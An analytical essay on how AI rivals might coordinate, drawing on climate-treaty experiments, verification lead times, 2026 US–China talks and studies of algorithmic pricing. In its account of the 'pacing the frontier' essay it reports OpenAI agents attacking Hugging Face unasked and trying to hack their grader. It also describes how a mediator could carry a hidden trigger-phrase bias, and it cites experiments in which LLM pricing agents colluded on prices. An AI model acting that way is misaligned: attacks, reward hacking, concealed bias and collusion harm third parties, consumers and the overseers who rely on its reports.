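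This has begun to happen. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Budget, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China. Solar and wind grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Forecasters predicted the temperature much better than they predicted the technology that would change governments' interests.

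Solar panels became cheap after Germany and other countries subsidised them when they were expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then produced them on an enormous scale. Few of these governments needed a global treaty before they started. The new technology made a hard problem easier, but it depended on this early support, which weakens it as an argument for waiting. Coordination tools may need similar early buyers, particularly those that Forethought expects the market to underfund.

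### How far AI resembles climate

An agreement on AI has the same free-riding problem, and the reward for staying out may be larger. A developer or state that races while its rivals hold back might become the world's dominant power, which a polluter rarely does when others cut their emissions.

In other respects, agreement looks easier for AI. Very few companies are at the frontier, and small groups do better in Barrett's model. If the example above had only three countries, all of them would join and stay. With four, one would gain by leaving while the other three kept to the agreement, so even the four laboratories that endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 could be too many for a stable agreement. The exact numbers don't apply to AI, since nobody knows the real costs and benefits. But the advantage of a small group would disappear if cheaper training let dozens of developers reach the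 frontier.

Safety also brings more private benefit than cutting emissions, where nearly all the gain goes to other countries. A developer whose system leaks customers' data or attacks another company can lose sales, face lawsuits and lose control of its own computers. It will therefore pay for some precautions without any agreement, as a country would if a cut cost less than 1. Anthropic's six-week delay may be partly an example. An agreement is needed for precautions that cost the developer more than its own share of the benefit.

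Harm from AI may also arrive much faster. People who run companies and governments today can expect to live with the consequences, whereas much of the damage from their emissions will fall on later generations. That should make them more willing to act, but faster harm also leaves less time to recover from a bad start. Climate negotiators have had more than thirty years to try again after each weak agreement, and clean energy took decades to become cheap.

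The closest parallel with the Montreal Protocol may be the supply of AI chips. Chemical companies had substitutes for refrigerants, but nobody has an obvious substitute to offer a company that wants a more capable model. However, a few factories make the chips that frontier training requires, so states that controlled those factories could sell only to countries that accepted an agreement. A holdout would keep the chips it already had but lose access to new ones. It could try to build its own factories, and a long delay before the agreement would give it more time.

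## When better forecasts help agreement and when they hinder it

Climate models predicted average temperatures well, but scientists still cannot say exactly how much warming would set off a catastrophe. By one widely discussed estimate, the large polar ice sheets could collapse once carbon dioxide passes a threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. A forecast that located this threshold precisely might discourage governments from free-riding. When damage grows gradually, a government that free-rides makes things only slightly worse for itself, but near a known threshold it may trigger a catastrophe that harms every country, including its own. But better forecasts can show governments who would gain and who would lose from an agreement, and the losers may then refuse to sign.

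### A danger line that everyone can see

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the first possibility with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and up to ten more for €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but they could buy less than they had pledged.

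If each player buys only the ten cheap chips, the group has just 100, so it also needs expensive ones. If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends €6, gets back €7.50 and avoids the loss. A player who bought one chip fewer would save €1 but lose €15.05, so anyone who expects the others to buy 15 has good reason to do the same. The players' problem becomes assuring each other that they will buy enough, because a player who expects the others to buy nothing still has no reason to buy anything.

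Now suppose the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the usual €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The whole group gains €2 from the chip, but because the buyer gets back less than the chip's price, each player again has an incentive to free-ride.

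The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Of the 20 groups that knew where the line was, 18 stayed on the safe side of it. Ten of these 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten stayed on the safe side. Of the 20 groups that did not know where the line was, 16 were certain to cross it and the other four had at least an 80% chance of crossing it. Members of these groups pledged slightly more than players who knew the line, but bought only about half as much.

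In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how precise the forecast had to be. The buyer of a €1 chip gets back €0.05 plus €15 divided by the width of the forecast range in chips. This is more than €1 only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, or roughly 5% on either side of 150.

| Where the line could lie | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
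|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None for certain, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty and did not save a single group. Narrowing it to 10 made a large difference. (The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they may come from the same groups.)

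The required precision depends on how much the players could lose. If each stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation would in theory hold even with the widest range. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the stakes are high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A disaster that threatened everyone's survival might therefore keep parties cooperating even if the forecast were vague, provided each believed that it would suffer too.

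Real forecasts also improve while the parties are already acting. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. Some groups knew they needed to raise $120, while others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Some of the groups with an uncertain target received a better forecast halfway through.

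| What the group knew | Average contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow forecast raised contributions even though it came late. The difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow forecast contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $22 out of $40.

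These groups could still reach safety when the warning arrived, but Barrett and Dannenberg caution that a real warning may come too late or be a false alarm.

### Learning who would win and who would lose

The second effect can arise with only two countries. Suppose A and B are considering a pause in AI development, and the added safety is worth 6 to each. The country that would otherwise have won the race would lose 10 by pausing, and the other would lose nothing. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 6 − 5 = 1 from the pause, so both sign.

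If they learn beforehand that A would win, A expects 6 − 10 = −4 from the pause and refuses. B would have gained 6, so the two countries miss out on a pause with a combined value of 2. An uncertain forecast can have the same effect, because A refuses whenever it puts its chance of winning above 60%.

This is another example of the veil of ignorance, like the earlier choice between a guaranteed fifth and a one-in-five chance of everything. Here too, signing early helps only if the agreement still binds A once A discovers that it is ahead.

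Na and Shin (1998) made this argument about environmental treaties in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. They concluded that countries are more likely to cooperate the sooner they negotiate, because countries look more alike before they know how a problem will affect them. Better scientific information may therefore do more harm than good.

Their model has three countries. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, by Finus and Pintassilgo, extends it to any number. Suppose each unit of effort, whichever country makes it, is worth 1 to the first country, 2 to the second and 3 to the third, and a country that makes an effort of y pays y²/2. Treaty members choose the efforts that are best for them as a group.

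Before the countries know which of them will benefit most, each expects a unit of effort to be worth 2. If all three join, each makes an effort of 6 and expects 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that left would also expect 18, because the others would do less, so it has no reason to leave. Once they know, the country that benefits least gets 18 − 18 = 0 from the treaty and would get 10.5 by leaving. A treaty between any two of them would also fail, so the combined gain falls from 54 to 29.

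Side payments can save the treaty. The country that benefits most gets 36 from it and would get only 22.5 by leaving. If it gave 11 to the country that benefits least and 1 to the third, all three would prefer to stay. Similarly, B could save the pause by giving A something worth between 4 and 6.

Better information can even help when countries can pay each other. In the model with these payments, ten or more countries do better on average if they negotiate after learning who benefits than if they never learn. A treaty among very different countries creates larger gains to share. Fujita also allows side payments and finds that it makes little difference whether countries negotiate before or after learning. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) use a richer climate model that includes payments and reach much more positive conclusions about learning.

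What the countries learn also matters. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, find that learning always helps if it reveals only how large the benefits are and every country benefits equally. They consider cases where learning does harm to be exceptions. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds that uncertainty by itself makes agreements smaller, while learning can make them larger or smaller.

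Uncertainty about who will gain can also stop a reform that would benefit most people. Fernandez and Rodrik's work on trade policy found a bias towards the status quo when nobody can identify the winners beforehand. Suppose five members of a council vote on a reform. Two know that they will gain 4 points each. Of the other three, one will gain 4 and two will lose 3, but none of them knows which. Each of the three expects to lose two-thirds of a point on average, so the reform fails by three votes to two. If they knew, the one who gains would vote for the reform and it would pass by three votes to two. A good forecast might therefore help a legislature approve an agreement, even if the forecast makes that agreement harder to negotiate with a rival.

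### Whether rivals would believe an AI forecast

All these models assume the parties believe the same forecast. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests AI could make this more likely, because a trusted system with a strong general record could "help to align expectations between parties".

In 2024, expert human forecasters outperformed the best language models on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about events that haven't happened yet. Professional forecasters also beat AI systems in the first tournaments between the two on the forecasting platform Metaculus. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to how today's systems compare with human experts.

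Even a system that beats the best human forecasters on such questions would have shown its skill mainly on events that happen often enough to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain disaster at 2% a year and another at 5%. Ten years without the disaster would surprise neither, since the first gave that an 82% chance and the second 60%. If they disagreed in the same way about 1,000 separate questions, the first would expect 20 events and the second 50, and it would soon be clear who was closer. An AI could earn a reputation by predicting elections and interest rates, but this would be only indirect evidence that it can predict a loss of control over AI, which nobody has seen happen.

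Predictions about rivals are also difficult because the rivals can read them. If a forecast of a dangerous race persuades both sides to slow down, it may look wrong because the race never happens. A forecast that one side is about to gain overwhelming power could provoke the war that both sides fear. A government might also mislead the forecaster about its plans, as it might mislead a mediator.

Governments have often disagreed about which forecast to trust. Frankel and Rockett compared ten models of the world economy and found that governments that coordinated their policies using the wrong model could end up worse off than with no agreement. According to Kolstad, Richard Cooper's study of treaties against infectious disease found that countries cooperated only once they had resolved most of the uncertainty. Cooper's finding fits the idea that a shared forecast helps, although producing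 one took more than a skilled forecaster.

Governments that accept the same evidence may still disagree about what to do. In 2001, President Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge as a reason to oppose the Kyoto Protocol. The European Commission acknowledged the remaining uncertainties but argued that delay could make the damage worse. Similarly, one state could treat an AI forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe as a reason to stop, while another could treat it as a risk worth taking.

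### A shared danger or a likely winner

In the pause example, A signs if the safety it gains is worth more than 10 times its chance of winning. Better forecasts could change A's estimates of both. If A learns that it has a 70% chance of winning and that the pause is still worth only 6, it refuses. If it also learns that the race is twice as dangerous as it thought, the pause is worth 12, and A signs even if it is certain to win. A credible forecast of a shared catastrophe could therefore persuade a party to sign even after it learns that it is ahead.

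But such a forecast may be hard to make precise. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that larger training runs and better methods together improved AI as much as multiplying training computation by more than 30 each year. At that rate, if forecasters knew the danger line only to within a factor of ten in this effective computation, a developer could go from the lowest estimate to the highest in about eight months, which is less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

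The line might also differ between developers. The students all faced the same fixed line, but a developer might believe it could safely go further than its rivals, either because it has better safety methods or because it is overconfident. Crossing the line in the experiments brought no special reward, whereas a developer might expect to win the race by crossing it safely.

Governments could set their own limit, such as a fixed amount of training computation. Inspectors could check compliance, but the only consequence of exceeding the limit would be whatever penalties governments were willing to impose. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted a limit based on science because a purely political one would not be credible.

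Forecasts of who is winning have fewer of these difficulties. Forecasters can check them every few months against new models, chip purchases and revenue, so AI systems can build up a track record. Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones, such as ChinaTalk's, have already made it somewhat clearer who is ahead. AI forecasting may therefore become reliable about the likely winner before the shared danger. If it does, the leader will have more reason to refuse a pause on equal terms, and the others will have to offer it something for agreeing. That would be difficult if the leader expected to gain more from the race than they could offer.

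## Whether the tools will arrive before competitive pressure hardens

A leader may demand more and more in return for a pause while everyone waits for better tools. Waiting makes sense only if the tools are in use before those demands become too great to meet. Both processes are under way, but at different speeds.

### Four dates for every tool

A coordination tool arrives in stages. The underlying AI has to be good enough, somebody has to build a secure product, rivals have to trust it, and institutions have to adopt it. A forecast of AI capabilities is little help in estimating how long the later stages will take.

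AI arbitration, which Forethought considers one of the more achievable tools, shows how far apart these dates can be. Two companies would agree in their contract to send disputes to an AI arbitrator. The arbitrator would first explain how it reads the contract and ask both sides to confirm. If a dispute arose, it would collect records, interview each side, consider how people with different views would argue the case, and give reasons for its decision. It could then release money from escrow. A party that objected could pay a small fee for a closer review or a larger one for human auditors.

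Language models can already do basic versions of most of this. But they can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, and the full version needs a degree of neutrality that nobody can achieve today. Even if an arbitrator were neutral, people would need to be convinced of that before they staked much on its decisions. Courts would also have to recognise those decisions, unless the contract enforced itself. Companies may not rely on such clauses until courts have tested them, which can't happen until somebody relies on them. Forethought sees these obstacles as reasons to start early.

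Its suggested starting points are informal disputes, internal pilots and online platforms, because low-stakes uses need less security. On that path, governments would adopt the tools for diplomacy well after companies adopt them for business. A company can try an arbitrator on a hundred small contracts and drop it if the results are poor. A government can't run a similar trial on arms treaties, because it doesn't have enough low-stakes ones to test and no higher court could correct a mistake.

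| Tool | What exists | What is missing | Published lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediators | The Habermas Machine and some commercial facilitation services | Protection against lies and planted instructions, and tests in high-stakes disputes | No date |
| Delegates | Agents that trade cheap goods for their owners | Security for important talks, and dependable loyalty | No date |
| Arbitrators | Basic reading of contracts and evidence | Neutrality that both sides can check, and legal recognition | No date |
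| Forecasting tools | Systems with a record on common events | A record on rare disasters, and rivals' trust | No date |
| Chip registers and inspections | Established methods of counting and inspecting | Permission to enter the sites | Under 1 year |
| Guarantee devices fitted to existing chips | Designs | A secure working version, then production and installation | 2–3 years |
| Chips that securely count their own operations | Designs | Development, then replacement of older chips | 5.5–8 years |
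| Commitment devices | Escrow, and programs that can read each other | A penalty that still works on a party that has become much stronger | No date |

Each lead time is the sum of development and installation time, as estimated by Scher and Thiergart and by Ansari, counted from when serious work starts. If that work had started in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, chips that count their own operations would become common enough for a treaty sometime between late 2031 and the spring of 2034.

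Software tools don't require new factories, so a good mediator or delegate could become available much sooner than tools that do. Rivals would probably need most of the remaining time to learn to trust it. A cleverer model alone cannot shorten that period, and each new version may have to build its reputation again.

### Five ways in which restraint gets more expensive

Investment is one way competitive pressure hardens, because a developer gives up more by stopping once it has paid for a data centre. Suppose a data centre costs 8 to build and 1 to run, and the models trained there will earn 10. Before construction, a developer that agrees not to train gives up a profit of 1. Afterwards it gives up 9, because the 8 is gone either way, so the compensation needed for a deal rises from 1 to 9. If the agreement lets the developer use the building to serve customers and earn 7 instead of 10, it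 gives up only 3. The terms of a late agreement therefore matter more than those of an early one.

Shareholders add to the pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and the buyers presumably expect the company to grow.

Rivals are also catching up. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in the Arena ratings, which rank models by users' preferences. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) takes this figure from Stanford University's AI Index. The ratings may hide a larger gap in difficult work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A developer with a small lead can lose its position by pausing even briefly.

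But a close race can also help agreement. In the earlier example of dividing power, the bargaining range was widest when both sides had an even chance of winning. Close rivals risk more by pausing alone, but they also gain more by pausing together. A growing number of capable rivals is a greater obstacle, because each newcomer could free-ride.

Open models make newcomers more likely. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify them, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Open models can also be cheap to use. In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has published many of its models, charged $3.96 for a million tokens of output from V4 Pro. Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20, about five times as much, according to Global Times. A company that holds back its next model may therefore lose customers to a rival whose models regulators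 can no longer control. The effect is weaker for an agreement on future training, because a copy of an old model isn't enough to train a larger one.

Reliance on agents makes a pause more disruptive within each company. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. A company that relies on agents this heavily could not switch them off for six months and carry on much as before, and its programmers may gradually lose the habit of working without them. An agreement could avoid most of this disruption by stopping new models but leaving old agents running, unless it was responding to a dangerous fault in the agents themselves.

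AI also speeds up AI research, so each week of delay loses more progress. If AI triples the speed of a developer's research, a 60-day pause gives up 180 days of progress at the old rate, and a rival that keeps working gains that much ground. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and the difference roughly indicates how much more restraint he would accept if his competitors had to match it.

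### What companies had agreed by December 2026

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from an open letter of July 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adopted it that September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

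Amodei says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This supports having waited, at least until recently. He now thinks that "an extra year or two" of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

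His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help to do this, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed only to the first step, but the evaluators could also verify later promises about pace.

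Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay. The voluntary White House accord followed at the end of the month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, have had embedded access at Anthropic since mid-October.

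This was in place about a month after it was promised, and it required no new technology. But letting six people see one company's work is not an agreement between companies. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would require risk assessments, safety tests, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. A new Congress with a Democratic majority may be more willing to pass one, but President Trump could veto it.

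### What the United States and China had agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

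U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

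After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account says that AI should remain under human control but mentions no military limits. The same article reports that Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. It is still unclear which operations count as major, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

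The dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is uncertain whether it did. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in December that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, had apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit.

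So the two states now have only a promise to talk, an incident channel that may not be working, and an oral understanding that they describe differently. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggests that they should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Drafting those definitions is probably not holding up the channel. An AI mediator might produce a good draft in an afternoon, but skilled diplomats could also have written one since September.

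### Whether 2026 made restraint harder or easier

Alarming incidents this year made several leading companies more willing to slow down, so competitive pressure has not only grown. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal development and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic delayed its next training run, held back an advanced model from internal use and planned to move another 100 employees to safety and security work, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence.

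Investors did not obviously object either. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, and shareholders might react differently to a two-year delay, but the rise counts against the idea that a listed company cannot exercise any restraint.

Other evidence suggests that competitive pressure is hardening. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Anthropic later paused further general releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It may have taken its own precautions, but its rivals' caution did not visibly slow its releases.

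Governments moved less than companies did. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises China on AI strategy, responded to the American calls for a slowdown by saying that "development is paramount".

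Gao would still accept limits on systems that can exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. These limits partly overlap with Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Neither man speaks for his government, but a narrow rule on self-improvement may have better prospects than a general slowdown.

A developer can become more willing to cooperate even as competitive pressure grows. Suppose a developer would lose 5 by holding back and values the added safety at 4, so it races. An incident then persuades it that the safety is worth 7, and it becomes willing to sign an agreement. If the loss from holding back keeps growing by 1 a year, that willingness lasts two years, or less if the memory of the incident fades. A coordination tool that is ready only in the third year arrives too late, even though the developer was for a while more cooperative than it had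 ever been.

### Why faster progress need not favour the tools

Better AI improves mediators, delegates and inspectors, but it also strengthens rivals and accelerates research. Progress in AI therefore speeds up both the development of coordination tools and the hardening of competitive pressure, though not equally.

Suppose a tool needs two years of AI progress at today's rate, then three years for rivals to test it and institutions to adopt it. Suppose also that competitive pressure hardens after six years of AI progress at today's rate. If AI progress speeds up or slows down but testing and adoption still take three years, the dates change as follows.

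| Speed of AI progress | Tool in use after | Pressure hardens after |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 7 years | 12 years |
| Today's | 5 years | 6 years |
| Twice today's | 4 years | 3 years |
| Four times today's | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |

Faster progress makes the tool arrive earlier in every row. But if progress is more than a third faster than today, the tool still arrives after competitive pressure has hardened, because testing and adoption take three years. Greater optimism about AI capabilities therefore doesn't automatically justify greater optimism about waiting.

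The result would change if hardening also depended on slow human processes. Suppose pressure hardens after three years of AI progress plus three years of construction and changing habits. The tool then always comes first, by a margin that shrinks as progress accelerates. Data centres take time to build, and companies take time to reorganise around agents. But rivals' capabilities, open models and automated research probably follow AI progress much more closely, so the table is the better guide to them.

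AI might also shorten the human stages, for instance by testing a tool against millions of simulated disputes. Such tests could convince engineers sooner than they convince a parliament, and a suspicious rival might not accept simulations that someone else designed.

In this example, slowing AI progress would help the tools arrive in time. But except for short unilateral delays like Anthropic's, the parties need an agreement to slow down. A modest early deal, checked by inspectors and chip registers, could allow time to develop the tools that a more ambitious deal requires.

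### What AI timelines imply

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June 2026 that another year or two of present trends would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He contrasts this with the several years that Congress can take to act. In September he worried that even sooner, within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

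If those dates are right, most of the tools in the table would come too late for the first important decisions. Inspectors could count chips in time if governments let them in. Guarantee devices fitted to existing chips would arrive between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029 if serious work began in December 2026. An extra year or two of slower AI progress might leave enough time for these devices, but chips that count their own operations would still come too late without a much faster programme than Ansari expects.

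Amodei leads a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and his forecast could be wrong by many years. If such AI is still twenty years away, every published lead time fits with room to spare, and there would be time to try a mediator on commercial disputes before asking governments to trust it. Waiting for more information would also do less harm.

Competitive pressure would harden somewhat even on long timelines, because developers can build data centres, publish models and sell unregistered chips for years before anyone has a country of geniuses. The lead times also don't start until somebody begins the work. If governments spent the first fifteen of those twenty years assuming that AI would eventually supply the tools, chips that count their own operations would still arrive too late.

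## Who would control the tools

Whoever begins that work will also decide a lot about how the tools behave. The builder of a mediator chooses the underlying model and trains it on what counts as a fair deal. The operator handles both sides' secrets, and the owner can change or withdraw the service.

A mediator can favour one side without lying. In the earlier example of A and B, every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than a fight. If a mediator always proposed giving A 0.68, B would still do slightly better by accepting than by fighting, but A would get nine-tenths of the gain from peace.

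The owner can also influence which deals the parties consider. A long pause in AI development would cost an AI company money, so a mediator built by that company might suggest one less often than a neutral mediator would, even if nobody planned this. The parties would not see the proposals it left out.

### An American model for talks between the United States and China

Suppose an American company offers a mediator, built on its best model, to help the American and Chinese governments agree on a limit for AI that designs its own successors. Each government would confidentially tell the mediator the strictest limit it could accept. China would fear that its answer would reach Washington. The American government might worry that Chinese engineers who examined the model closely enough to trust it could also copy it.

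| What each side must check | What it can do today | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Training: whether the model favours one side | Run thousands of mock disputes, swap the parties' names and compare the proposals | A bias that appears only in real talks |
| Code: what the surrounding software does with each message | Read the code and build the program from it | A flaw that expert readers miss, as in the Underhanded C Contest |
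| Hardware: whether the computer is running the model they tested | Guard the computer jointly and compare the model's fingerprint with the tested copy | Tampering inside the chips, or attacks on the sealed environment |
| Data retention: what survives the talks | Allow no network connection, and destroy the storage together afterwards | A leak during the talks, or what a rival can infer from the proposals |

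Ordinary bias is the easiest problem to find. If the mediator favoured the American side in 70% of evenly balanced disputes, about 50 mock disputes would probably reveal it. If it favoured that side in 55%, the test would take about 800, which a computer could run quickly. But a developer could train the model to be fair except when a certain phrase appears, and choose a phrase that diplomats would use and testers wouldn't think of. Researchers cannot yet trace how a large model turns inputs into outputs well enough to rule this out. China could ask for the training records, but it would have trouble confirming that they described the model it was being offered.

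Data retention is easier to control if the computer is in the room. Forethought suggests research into how to show two parties exactly what code is running on a computer in front of them. But the company would have to put its model on a machine that Chinese officials help to guard, and it might refuse. An open model avoids this problem because anyone can already copy it, but it may be less capable, and its developer could still have trained a hidden bias into it.

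Each government could instead bring its own mediator, much as Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc supply its own processor to monitor chips. Two processors running the same program should give identical results, but two mediators almost never would. If one proposed 0.66 for A and the other 0.56, the governments could settle on the midpoint, 0.61. But each would then gain by training a more partisan mediator, and they would be bargaining again.

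Distrust of the mediator can prevent a deal even if the mediator is honest. The bargaining range between A and B is 0.2 wide. If each side fears a leak and overstates its minimum by more than 0.1, the mediator will report that no deal is possible.

For now, the two governments could safely use such a mediator for work that requires no secrets, such as drafting a definition of an AI incident from their public positions. Diplomats would read every word, so a biased draft could do only limited damage. But a mediator without access to secrets wouldn't help the governments find a compromise that neither dares to mention.

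### Who gets the better tools

Governments can afford AI delegates more easily than ordinary people can. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million tokens, a delegate that writes 100 million tokens to prepare for a negotiation costs $2,000. A foreign ministry would hardly notice this expense, but a tenant trying to recover a $1,500 deposit would spend more than the deposit itself. Forethought expects tools that need a lot of computing to help wealthy parties more by default.

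Access to the most advanced chips and AI models can depend more on permission than on price. The American chip restrictions apply however much China is willing to pay. When a developer pauses general releases, as Anthropic did, only the developer and those it chooses to share with can use any newer model.

Such limits can be sensible for safety, but they could let a company negotiate with its regulator using a better AI delegate than the regulator can get. Stronger agents win better deals and the losing side may not notice, so the regulator might never find out how much it had lost. But limited access doesn't always favour the developer. Anthropic withheld one model from its own staff too.

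Equal access would still leave small groups with an advantage. Suppose every two members of a group need one conversation between their delegates, and each conversation costs $1. Four companies would pay $6, while 10,000 residents would pay about $50 million. A central mediator would reduce the residents' 50 million conversations to 10,000 interviews, but all the residents would have to trust it.

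Small groups also have stronger motives to pay for coordination tools. If four companies raise prices and together gain $40 million from ten million customers, each company gains $10 million and each customer loses $4. Every company has reason to pay for a tool that helps them coordinate, but hardly any customer has reason to pay for one that helps customers respond. Forethought notes that small cliques with clear interests often find it easier to recognise and act on those interests, and thinks coordination across whole societies may lag behind.

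### Algorithms that keep prices high

Price-fixing offers the best evidence that AI agents can coordinate against the public. Sellers in a cartel agree to charge more than they would if they competed, and software can produce similar prices without any agreement.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early demonstration of pricing programs learning to collude. The programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation. They consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices, although they could not communicate. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. This also happened when the researchers varied costs, demand or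 the number of sellers.

These programs needed long training, which made them less practical for real sellers. Language models can set prices without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the other firm.

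The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first set repeated that profit was the priority, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A seller could therefore raise prices just by choosing a harmless-looking phrase.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first set of instructions. Each unit cost 1 to supply. In the last 50 rounds, the agents charged an average of 1.79, which was 22% above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm's profit was 27.19, also 22% above the 22.29 it would have earned at the competitive price.

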